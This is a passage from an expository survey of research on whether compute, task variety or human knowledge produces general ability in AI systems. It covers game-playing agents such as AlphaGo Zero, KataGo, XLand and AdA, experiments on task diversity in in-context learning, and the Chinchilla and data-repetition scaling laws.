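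Sevilla and colleagues collected rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $12 million for AlphaStar, both narrow systems, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3.

### Training by self-play

AlphaGo Zero learned by self-play, creating its own training data by playing against itself (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*). Its neural network receives the position of the stones and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network's parameters start at random values, so it plays almost randomly in its first games.

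Before each move, a search program looks ahead through possible continuations, using the network to select which ones to explore and to estimate how good the resulting positions are. The search usually finds a better move than the network would alone. After the game, the training program adjusts the parameters so that the network's move probabilities are closer to the search's choices and its position estimates are closer to the actual result. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

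A system that trains against a copy of itself always has an evenly matched opponent, whereas a fixed set of tasks can become too easy to learn from. DeepMind could therefore keep using more compute productively without adding new tasks. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

The same process explains why AlphaGo Zero learned only Go. Every game started with an empty board and followed the same rules, so even millions of games contained no information about chess. The network also couldn't have attempted another task, because it took only Go positions as input and could only place a stone or pass.

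DeepMind's next system, AlphaZero, used a single algorithm to master chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters each time. The learning method was general, but each network could play only one game, so AlphaZero is not a counterexample.

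Later Go programs needed far less hardware. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a program called QZero on seven graphics processors for five months, and it reached a level comparable to the original AlphaGo. QZero didn't use search during training. AlphaGo Zero therefore used so much compute partly because its training method was inefficient. A better method might have produced an even stronger Go player with the same compute, but there is no reason to expect it to have produced a more general system.

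### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Dota 2 and StarCraft II contain much more variety than Go. A Dota match lasts about 45 minutes and involves ten characters with different abilities, and much of the map is hidden from each team. OpenAI Five controlled a team of five and beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

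It played a reduced version of the game, though. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the restrictions:

- Both teams had to choose from 17 of the game's 117 heroes, as the playable characters are called.
- Nobody could use items that let a player control several units at once.
- Hand-written rules, not the network, decided which items OpenAI Five bought and controlled the courier that delivered them.

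OpenAI Five received the state of the game as a list of numbers instead of having to interpret the screen. It trained with 17 heroes and not with the other 100, so the result shows only how well it played with those 17. But a human professional who meets an unfamiliar hero can read its description and use what they know about similar ones.

AlphaStar faced fewer restrictions, but DeepMind trained a separate main agent for each of StarCraft II's three races, which are factions with different units and buildings. It also trained nine other agents to find weaknesses in the main ones. All three main agents reached Grandmaster, the game's highest league. A person who plays one race well can usually play the others reasonably well, but the results don't show whether any of the main agents could have done so, because each race had its own network.

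AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 games between humans, so its training data contained human knowledge. But all that knowledge was about StarCraft, and AlphaStar remained as narrow as the systems trained without human games.

### Weaknesses within Go

Self-play can leave large gaps in a program's ability, even within a single game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Human amateurs could beat their program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

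In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo form a large ring around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't recognise the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without computer help. Letting KataGo search further ahead made the attack less successful but didn't stop it.

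The probable reason is that such rings rarely appear when strong programs play each other. KataGo had trained on millions of games, but these were games between copies of itself, and the rules of Go allow far more variety than those games contained.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with these rings to its training. Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested this defence in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, along with two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91% of games against the version with the added positions, 81% against the version trained in repeated rounds, and 78% against the new network. Most of the successful attacks were new variations on the ring. KataGo evidently did not learn the general idea from a few examples of the missing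 situation.

The attacks show that a system can play very well on average and still make a mistake that a human beginner could learn to avoid. They don't show that KataGo is weak in ordinary play. The attackers could study its network and play it millions of times, and few systems have faced such a determined search for failures.

### Gato

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Zolna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind network that used a single set of parameters to play Atari games, caption images, hold simple conversations and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It trained on 604 control tasks as well as text and images. Most of the control data were recordings of specialised agents. Gato learned to imitate these agents by predicting their next action, much as GPT-3 predicts the next word.

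Gato scored at least half as well as the specialised agents on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat an average human on 23 Atari games. But a network of the same size that DeepMind trained only on Atari reached human level on 44. Training on many tasks therefore seems to have made Gato somewhat less skilled at each one, although the Atari network may also have benefited from more practice on Atari.

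To test whether training on some tasks helped the model learn others, DeepMind kept four tasks out of training and then gave the model a limited number of demonstrations of each. Training on the full mixture generally helped it learn a new task from fewer demonstrations, particularly when the mixture included similar tasks. It didn't help with the Atari game *Boxing*, perhaps because Atari images look so different from the rest of the data.

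Gato's limitations shouldn't all be blamed on the variety of its training. It had only 1.2 billion parameters, so that it could respond quickly enough to control a robot. Epoch estimates its training compute at 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, about an eightieth of GPT-3's. A larger network might have had enough capacity to learn all the tasks well.

### General models at chess, Go and video games

General-purpose language models can now play many games without special training, but in public results from 2025 and early 2026 they were far weaker than the best specialised programs. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for general models, which could not use chess engines. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated o3's rating at about 1200 and Grok 4's at about 800, roughly the level of casual players.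 The chess engine Stockfish is rated above 3500. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 models led Kaggle's chess ranking and played much better than the previous generation.

Grok 4's poor play cannot be due to a lack of total compute. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train it, about 1,500 times as much as was used for AlphaGo Zero. Very little of that would have gone towards chess.

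The type of network is not the main obstacle either. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a transformer on positions from 10 million chess games that Stockfish had evaluated. It had only 270 million parameters but reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. Like AlphaZero's chess network, it could only play chess.

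*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2025) found that mainstream language models struggled to reach even a beginner's level at Go. The paper's own model, LoGos, was trained on a mixture of Go data and general reasoning data, then with reinforcement learning. It played at a level comparable to human professionals and kept its general reasoning ability. A broadly trained model can therefore learn a specialised skill without losing its general ability, if its developers add the right training material.

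General models have also finished long video games. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue*, a game that AlphaGo Zero could not have attempted. Gemini used software that an independent engineer had written to give it information about the map and the state of the game. Its first full run took about 800 hours, compared with a few dozen for a typical human player.

### Other differences between the systems

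The comparison between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 shows that a large amount of compute is not sufficient for generality. It is much weaker evidence that variety caused GPT-3's generality, because the systems also differed in almost every other respect. GPT-3 had nearly 4,000 times as many parameters, which gave it far more room to store knowledge. It was trained to predict text, whereas AlphaGo Zero was trained to win at Go. People could also give GPT-3 any task they could put into words, while the game-playing systems' inputs and outputs ruled out other tasks before training began.

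The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B is a closer comparison to GPT-3. In 2023, Tsinghua University and the company BioMap trained this transformer, which has 100 billion parameters, to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Epoch estimates its training compute at 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice GPT-3's. It resembled GPT-3 in size, type of network and training method, but its abilities were limited to proteins. This is strong evidence that GPT-3's generality also depended on its training material, and not just on the use of a very large transformer trained by prediction.

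GPT-3's general ability could still be explained by the variety of web text or by the human knowledge it contains. AlphaStar learned from human games but stayed narrow, so human data from one narrow field isn't enough to produce general ability. This comparison leaves open whether GPT-3 would have become general with training data that was equally varied but lacked people's accumulated knowledge.

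Variety was also not enough without compute. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3 of different sizes, each on the same amount and mixture of text. The smallest had 125 million parameters and used about 1,400 times less compute than the largest. Given a few examples, it answered about 7% of the questions on a trivia test correctly, compared with 71% for the largest. Since the training text was equally varied for both, the improvement must come from the larger network and the extra compute used to train it.

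To separate the effect of variety from that of human knowledge, researchers would have to train a system on many different tasks without giving it any human writing. DeepMind did roughly this in a simulated world called XLand.

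## Experiments in simulated worlds

XLand followed several years of experiments with simpler video games, in which a program can easily generate new levels. Researchers can train one agent on 100 levels and another on 10,000, with the same network, learning method and amount of practice, and then test both on levels that neither has played. This isolates the effect of variety much better than comparing AlphaGo Zero with GPT-3 does.

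### Levels within a single game

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) introduced a game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without hitting an obstacle. They trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another agent on a new level for every attempt. Every agent practised for 256 million steps, so a larger set meant fewer attempts at each level. The agent with unlimited levels played about two million of them. If both agents' attempts were of similar length, an agent with 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times.

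They ran the experiment with a simple three-layer network and again with a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agents completed after training.

| Levels in training | Three-layer network, practised levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, practised levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
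| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 2,000 | 93 | 76 | 98 | 91 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 8,000 | 89 | 84 | 98 | 97 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

All agents with the same network used the same training compute, so the deeper network's improvement from 67% to 98% on new levels must have come from the variety of training levels. The deeper network's advantage over the simple one also depended on variety, growing from nothing with 100 training levels to 18 percentage points with 4,000. This comparison between networks does not control for compute, because the deeper network may have used more per step.

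Agents needed more training levels to generalize in harder games. In a maze game, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes but only 68% of new ones, and it took 64,000 training mazes to shrink the gap to one point. In a larger version of CoinRun with many coins to find, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. Agents trained on unlimited levels scored about 16 on new levels, more than the first group scored on the levels it had practised for two billion steps. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a large training set contains enough easy levels to teach skills that help with the hard ones.

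Several regularisation techniques also improved results on new levels when the number of training levels was fixed at 500. Making some of the agent's actions random helped most. This fits Ngo's expectation that regularisation would help networks handle new examples of a familiar task.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels of a game before they scored as well on new levels as on the training levels. Larger networks learned faster, and after training on 500 levels they also did better on new ones. A simple three-layer network that researchers often used for Atari games almost completely failed to learn.

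In another Procgen experiment, the agent played the levels in a fixed order, as in an ordinary video game. It always started at the first level and moved on only after completing the current one. It became competent at the early levels and seemed to be making progress. When the researchers put the levels in a random order, they found that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general. An agent can therefore use a great deal of compute and keep improving its score while learning only how to play one sequence of levels.

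These results concern only the variety of levels within a game. The researchers trained separate agents for each of the 16 games, so no agent had to learn a new goal.

### Uncertainty about a new level

Reinforcement learning theory distinguishes fully observed problems such as chess, where players can see everything relevant, from partially observed ones such as poker, where some of it is hidden. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021) proved that even a fully observed game effectively becomes partially observed when an agent has to generalise from a limited set of levels. The agent may see the whole level on the screen, but its experience is consistent with several accounts of how that level works. They call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge and POMDP stands for "partially observable Markov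 decision process".

For example, suppose every level has two doors, and only one of them opens. In the practice levels, an agent can memorise which door opens, so the best policy is to walk straight to it. In a new level, its best guess may be wrong, and if it always acts on that guess, it may push against the locked door until time runs out. Trying the other door after a failure would always work, but an agent that has memorised the answers never needs a second attempt, so practice on a few levels doesn't teach it to make one.

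Ghosh and colleagues used an ensemble, a group of policies that together approximate how uncertain the agent should be. It generalised significantly better on Procgen than existing methods. More varied levels reduce the agent's uncertainty, but this result suggests that a better learning method can also improve generalisation from the levels a developer already has.

### How XLand generates tasks

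*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D space in which DeepMind varied the goals as well as the levels. A program creates each task from a world, a game and a set of other players.

To make a world, the program chooses the size of a rectangular grid and fills it with ready-made tiles, including ramps between floors of different heights. Rules about which tiles can be neighbours keep the playable areas connected. The program then adds cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours, along with up to three players. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object in place for five seconds or sends an object or another player back to its starting point. A nine-by-nine grid allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts, not counting the positions of objects.

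A game consists of one goal for each player. The program builds each goal by joining simple relations with "and", "or" and "not". About 200 relations are available, such as being near something, holding it, seeing it or being on a certain floor. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is not to be seen by the seeker. If a goal can have three alternatives with three relations each, there are more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games. A task lasts 900 time steps, and a player earns a point for each step in which its goal is met.

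The other players range from one that never moves to agents from earlier stages of the project. The agent in training sees the world from a first-person view and receives its own goal. It doesn't receive the other players' goals or its own score, so it has to judge from what it sees whether it has succeeded.

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. Before training on a task, the agent therefore attempts it ten times, and so does a control policy that acts at random. The task goes into training only if all of these conditions hold:

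- The agent rarely gets a high score, so it still has something to learn.
- The agent very probably beats the random policy by a set margin, so it can already make some progress.
- The random policy scores badly, so the task requires some skill.

DeepMind trained a population of agents at the same time, each with its own thresholds for these conditions. It regularly replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones, which let the thresholds change as the agents improved. It also trained five generations in sequence, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

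Without task selection, the score at the tenth percentile, which measures how well an agent does on its weaker tasks, fell by about 65%. In an experiment with untrained agents, the agents learned nothing useful when training left out both task selection and a technique that encouraged exploration. The agents therefore needed tasks of suitable difficulty as well as a practically unlimited supply of varied tasks.

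### XLand's results on new games

The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games. DeepMind tested it on 1,678 held-out combinations of a world and a game, each with seven different sets of other players, making 11,746 tasks. It scored at least one point in 95% of them. The researchers examined the rest and judged them impossible even for a human. For instance, one kind of task required the agent to make an uncooperative opponent hold an object.

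A threshold of one point out of 900 is easy to meet, though. DeepMind also compared the agent's scores with an estimate of the best achievable score, based on the strongest mixture of agents it had trained. The agent reached 112% of this reference on the median task and 82% at the tenth percentile. These figures show that the agent was consistent across tasks, but they don't measure how close it came to the best possible score, because the reference isn't based on perfect play.

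The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand, some of which the generator could not have produced. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor without a ramp, whereas every training world had ramps wherever the player needed them. The agent threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. The researchers avoided calling this a plan, since the agent may just have thrown things around out of habit when nothing else worked.

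The agent failed when it had to build several ramps. In other tasks it fell into a chasm and couldn't get out, probably because no training world contained a place where a player could get trapped. It also failed to lead another player to a particular floor, even though that player was following it. The agent could have discovered this only by experimenting with the other player's behaviour.

DeepMind then gave the agent about 30 minutes of extra training on each of several hand-designed tasks. Its average score rose from 39% of the 900-point maximum to 77%. An agent trained from scratch for the same 30 minutes reached 9%, and in most cases scored zero. Chollet's definition of intelligence gives this speed of learning more weight than the test scores. But the trained agent could already move, climb ramps and pick things up, so the comparison partly measures familiarity with XLand's controls.

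The results don't show how much of the agent's ability came from variety. DeepMind's main comparisons changed the learning method, not the number of games, and the agent had used far more compute than the new agent it competed with.

### Separate tests of variety and model size

In a follow-up project at DeepMind, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) varied the number of tasks and the size of the network separately. Their paper, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, describes an agent called AdA, trained in a new version of XLand where objects can react with each other. For example, bringing a yellow sphere close to a black cube might turn them into a purple pyramid. The agent often can't see these rules and has to discover them by experiment. It gets several trials at the same task and has to learn in context from the earlier ones.

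In one held-out task, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. Bringing one pair of objects together produces a black cube, while another pair destroys the ingredients. AdA tried different combinations in its early trials and then repeated the successful one more efficiently. DeepMind gave 30 such tasks to AdA and to 100 human players, who had first completed 23 practice tasks. AdA's scores improved with additional trials at least as quickly as the humans' did.

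Bauer and colleagues tested the effect of variety by training agents on a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds combined with 50,000 games) or a pool of 25 billion (50,000 worlds combined with 500,000 games). They trained networks of two sizes on each pool for 25 billion steps. At both sizes, the agent trained on the larger pool did better on new tasks, particularly those where agents tended to score badly. The larger network benefited more from the extra variety.

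The agents could have practised only a small part of either pool. Each selected task used at least 30 attempts of at least 75 steps, or 2,250 steps in total, so 25 billion steps allowed at most 11 million tasks. An agent that drew evenly from the small pool would have met each world up to 2,800 times and each game up to 220 times. With the large pool, these figures fall to about 220 and 22. Since neither agent came close to running out of combinations, the large pool probably helped because it had more distinct worlds and games.

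A further experiment kept the number of tasks roughly constant but made them less varied. Some agents trained in thousands of different landscapes, and others trained in a single empty room where only the starting positions and games changed. In the empty room, performance got worse once the network grew beyond 42 million parameters, while in the varied landscapes it kept improving up to 75 million, the largest size tested. This suggests that a large network is worth using only in a complex world. The evidence is only indicative, because the two groups began by imitating different teachers and each was tested in its own kind of world.

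To test the effect of model size, the researchers trained seven networks whose main component, a transformer, had between 6 million and 265 million parameters. After the same number of training steps, larger networks did better, and their advantage grew when they had more trials in which to adapt.

But larger networks also use more compute per step. When Bauer and colleagues compared the networks at an equal total of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the best had about 57 million parameters. With that much compute, the smallest network could practise for 97 billion steps and the largest for 5 billion. Part of the large networks' compute use was due to software that ran them inefficiently during play. When only the compute used for learning was counted, larger networks still performed better, but by a smaller margin.

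### What more compute achieves within a game

Researchers can measure the effect of compute very precisely in the board game Hex, where two players take turns placing pieces on a grid and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's self-play method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying network size and training length.

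Jones measured skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Between random and perfect play, ten times as much compute added about 500 points. Doubling the compute therefore adds

500 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 150 points,

which is enough to win roughly two games in three. Jones noted that a very simple model gives the same answer. If each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time. This may be a coincidence, or it may mean that additional compute works like a larger collection of strategies to choose from.

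Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. On a 9×9 board, an agent could reach perfect play in under three hours on one graphics card. More compute could not improve its play after that, because it was already perfect.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that agents' Elo ratings in the board games Connect Four and Pentago increased with the logarithm of compute, provided the network's size was well matched to the compute budget.

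Video games are less regular. In October 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, published results for Starpilot, one of the Procgen games, and Craftax, in which the player collects resources, fights enemies and works through a series of dungeon levels. Average scores didn't rise smoothly with compute, so the Google DeepMind researchers used Elo here too. They had two agents play the same generated world separately and counted the higher score as a win. For Craftax, the fitted formula was approximately

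Elo ≈ 224 · log₁₀ C − 1,987,

where C is training compute in FLOP and an agent that acts at random has a rating of zero. Ten times the compute adds 224 points, which corresponds to winning about 78% of comparisons.

The formula was fitted to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP but was still fairly accurate for an agent trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP, predicting a rating of 2,267 when the agent reached 2,186. This agent scored 54.0% on the Craftax benchmark, compared with a previous best of 20.6%, but it had also played 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier record holder. Both games can generate new levels, so longer runs may have helped partly because the agent saw more levels.

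The best network size in Craftax did not follow a single law as training compute increased. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, the smaller one was better at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the larger one was ahead again at 10¹⁵ FLOP.

Zheng and colleagues think the cause is how Craftax rewards different skills. Agents first learned to fight, which is relatively easy. They then learned to enter the first dungeon, which earns more reward but doesn't require fighting, and they largely stopped fighting while they learned it. Because one skill was replacing another, a larger network's extra capacity was of little use, and the smaller network could train for more steps with the same compute. Records of what the agents achieved during training support this explanation. The researchers concluded that there may be no scaling law that holds for every RL environment.

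In all these experiments, more compute made agents better at the game they trained on. Jones used separate networks for each board size, so an agent that played perfectly on a small board gained no ability on a larger one. Zheng and colleagues tested their agents in new worlds, but always within the same game.

### Abilities outside the training worlds

XLand's agents were much more general than these single-game players, but only within XLand. AdA received each goal as six numbers, which stood for a relation, the shape and colour of each of two objects, and whether the relation should be true or false. Its outputs controlled a body in the simulation. Nobody could have asked it to add two numbers or translate a sentence, and its training would not have taught it to do either.

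Even within XLand, AdA struggled with situations that were rare in training. In a task called Spacer Tool, the player has to bring together two objects that vanish if the player lifts or touches them, so the player has to push them with a third object. Humans could do this but AdA couldn't, and Bauer and colleagues note that XLand's tasks rarely require using one object to move another. They also showed AdA how a human solved some of the tasks, which helped a great deal in some cases but couldn't make up for skills missing from its training.

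A shortage of compute could explain some of AdA's failures. The published figure for compute per step implies that its main single-agent run used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/150 of GPT-3's total, not counting its teacher or the screening of tasks. With a larger run, AdA might have handled rare situations such as Spacer Tool better, as larger networks did on the harder test tasks, but it could not have learned about subjects that XLand doesn't contain.

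XLand is partial evidence that variety can produce general ability without human knowledge. Its agents learned without any human writing or recordings of human play, and could handle thousands of games they had never seen. But people had chosen the shapes, relations and physical rules that the program used to build every task, and the agents' abilities stayed within that range. To test whether variety can produce competence in subjects as different as law and chemistry, researchers need training material that covers those subjects, and most such material is text.

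## Experiments on text prediction

Text from the web covers law, chemistry and most other subjects, but nobody can count the tasks it contains. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by training small transformers on sequences of numbers, where they could set the number of tasks exactly (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*).

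### The number of tasks a model needs

Each task in this experiment is a hidden list of eight weights. To create an example, a program draws eight random inputs, multiplies each by its weight, sums the results, and adds random noise to get the answer. The transformer receives up to 16 examples of the same task and has to predict each answer from the examples before it. It isn't given the weights, so it has to infer them in context, much as GPT-3 learns to solve a word puzzle from a few examples.

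Raventós and colleagues chose a fixed set of training tasks at random and generated new examples of them throughout training. They then tested the transformer on tasks outside the set. Every run in the main comparison used 128 million sequences, so compute stayed the same and only the number of tasks changed.

The experiment compared the transformer with two reference predictors. The first is the best possible predictor on the training tasks. It stores the weights of every training task and averages them, giving more influence to tasks that better fit the examples so far. The second is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that is the best possible predictor on new tasks. It estimates the weights directly from the examples, without using the training tasks.

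For example, suppose each task has only one weight, the training tasks have weights of 1 and 3, and a new task has a weight of 2.5. The first example has an input of 2 and an answer of 5. A weight of 1 predicts an answer of 2, and a weight of 3 predicts 6, so the memorising predictor settles on 3. Further examples only make it more certain, and its error never goes away. With the experiment's noise variance of 0.25, ridge regression estimates the weight as

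(2 × 5) / (2² + 0.25) ≈ 2.35,

and it gets closer to 2.5 as more examples arrive.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it began to outperform that predictor on new tasks, and with about 32,000 it performed as well as ridge regression. This is surprising, because memorising would still have given it a lower training loss. Ngo had worried about the reverse, that training would produce narrow tricks even when a general solution had a lower loss.

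The researchers then repeated the runs with two and four times as much training on the same tasks. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra training moved the transformer closer to the memorising predictor and made it worse at new tasks. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra training made it better at new tasks. The theorem on task diversity does not predict the harm below the threshold, because its bound on the error always falls as the number of examples per task grows.

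The threshold rose fairly slowly as the tasks became more complex, from roughly 16,000 tasks for eight weights to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. The range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the transformer didn't need examples from every part of that range. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, probably because it had less room to memorise. A developer who uses extra compute to train a larger network may therefore also need more varied data.

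Later work disputes how permanent the switch is. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that, even above the threshold, the transformer kept moving closer to both the memorising predictor and ridge regression. Its relative distance to the two was shifting in favour of the memorising predictor, so very long training might eventually lead to memorisation at any of the task counts in the study. Raventós and colleagues had trained their small transformer four times longer and the threshold did not move, but that may not have been long enough to show the effect.

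*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers a possible explanation for both results. Memorising takes longer when there are more tasks, while the general method takes about the same time to form however many there are, so with enough tasks the general method forms first. The paper also finds a second threshold, probably due to the network's limited capacity to store and retrieve separate tasks. If the first threshold depends on which method forms first, the number of tasks needed could rise with the length of training.

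Two papers from late 2026 find similar effects in simplified models. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, loss on the training data always falls during training, but loss on test data rises when there are few tasks and falls when there are many. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* raised the number of tasks from 24 to 192 while keeping the total number of training prompts at 1.2 million. The gap in performance between familiar and new tasks narrowed for both types of learner in the study, although one became less accurate on the familiar tasks.

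### Task count and model size

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) varied the number of tasks and the size of the network together. They created the tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they chose a random formula to mix the pixels of every image and randomly shuffled which label belonged to which digit. The transformer received a series of scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next image.

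When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorised them all and gained nothing from the examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to recognise which of its training tasks it was facing. It learned from examples of new tasks only when it had at least 8,192 training tasks and a large enough network. A simpler network received one image at a time, so it couldn't learn from examples and never generalised to new tasks. Making it larger only let it memorise more tasks.

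The ability to learn carried over to other images. After training only on scrambled digits, the transformer was given 99 labelled pictures of clothing and identified the next one correctly 62% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Ordinary training on the same 99 pictures gave 51% accuracy. On CIFAR10, a set of colour photographs, the transformer's accuracy was only 19%.

Kirsch and colleagues found that a network had to be large to generalise, while Raventós and colleagues found that a larger network needed more tasks to do so. These results are consistent if a network needs a certain size to carry out a general method, and any capacity beyond that makes memorising easier. Both experiments produced variety easily with a random number generator, but only within one type of problem, and each transformer learned to solve only the type it had practised.

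### The Chinchilla law

Researchers who train models on real text can't set the number of tasks, so they usually measure the number of tokens. In the best-known study of this kind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text can't be predicted perfectly. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and α and β are their scaling exponents.

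Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants were wrong, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and obtained

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

The formula shows how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. In this table, each model has a quarter of the parameters and four times the training tokens of the one above it, so all three would use about 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

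| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 0.081 | 0.080 | 1.978 |
| 17.5 billion | 4.8 trillion | 0.132 | 0.048 | 1.997 |

The first row describes Gopher, a DeepMind model that was much too large for the amount of text it trained on. The second is close to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their prediction. Chinchilla used a similar amount of compute to Gopher but did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher. A small difference in loss can therefore correspond to a noticeable difference in general ability.

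The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio stays almost constant as compute grows because α and β are nearly equal. Compute and text are therefore complements. With Gopher's 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.95 even for an infinitely large model, because a larger model does not reduce the third term.

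Developers now often exceed this ratio on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the ratio gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on much more text is cheaper to run, which increases the demand for text.

D measures the number of tokens but not their variety, so the fitted constants apply only to the mixture of text in the experiments, and the law applies to additional tokens only if they come from a similar mixture. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) partly addresses this limitation by adding each domain's share of the training data to the formula. The extended law, fitted to models with fewer than a billion parameters, could predict the best mixture for a model with 8 billion. The best mixture is the one that gives the lowest loss on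 a target the developer chooses, so a developer who wants a general model still has to decide what the target should contain.

### The cost of repeating text

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure how much this repetition hurts performance. In one comparison, two 8.7-billion-parameter models were each trained on 178 billion tokens. One was trained only on new text, while the other made four passes, or epochs, through 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

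Further repetition was less useful. Muennighoff and colleagues adapted the Chinchilla law by replacing D with an effective amount of data,

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. For a developer with 100 billion unique tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Passes through the text | Tokens processed (billions) | Equivalent in new tokens (billions) |
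|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 372 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,048 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1,489 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1,600 |

Using more compute to repeat a collection of text can therefore help at most as much as making the collection 16 times larger. Even this limit is optimistic. The formula assumes that repetition never does harm, but some models' loss began to rise when they were trained on the same text too many times.

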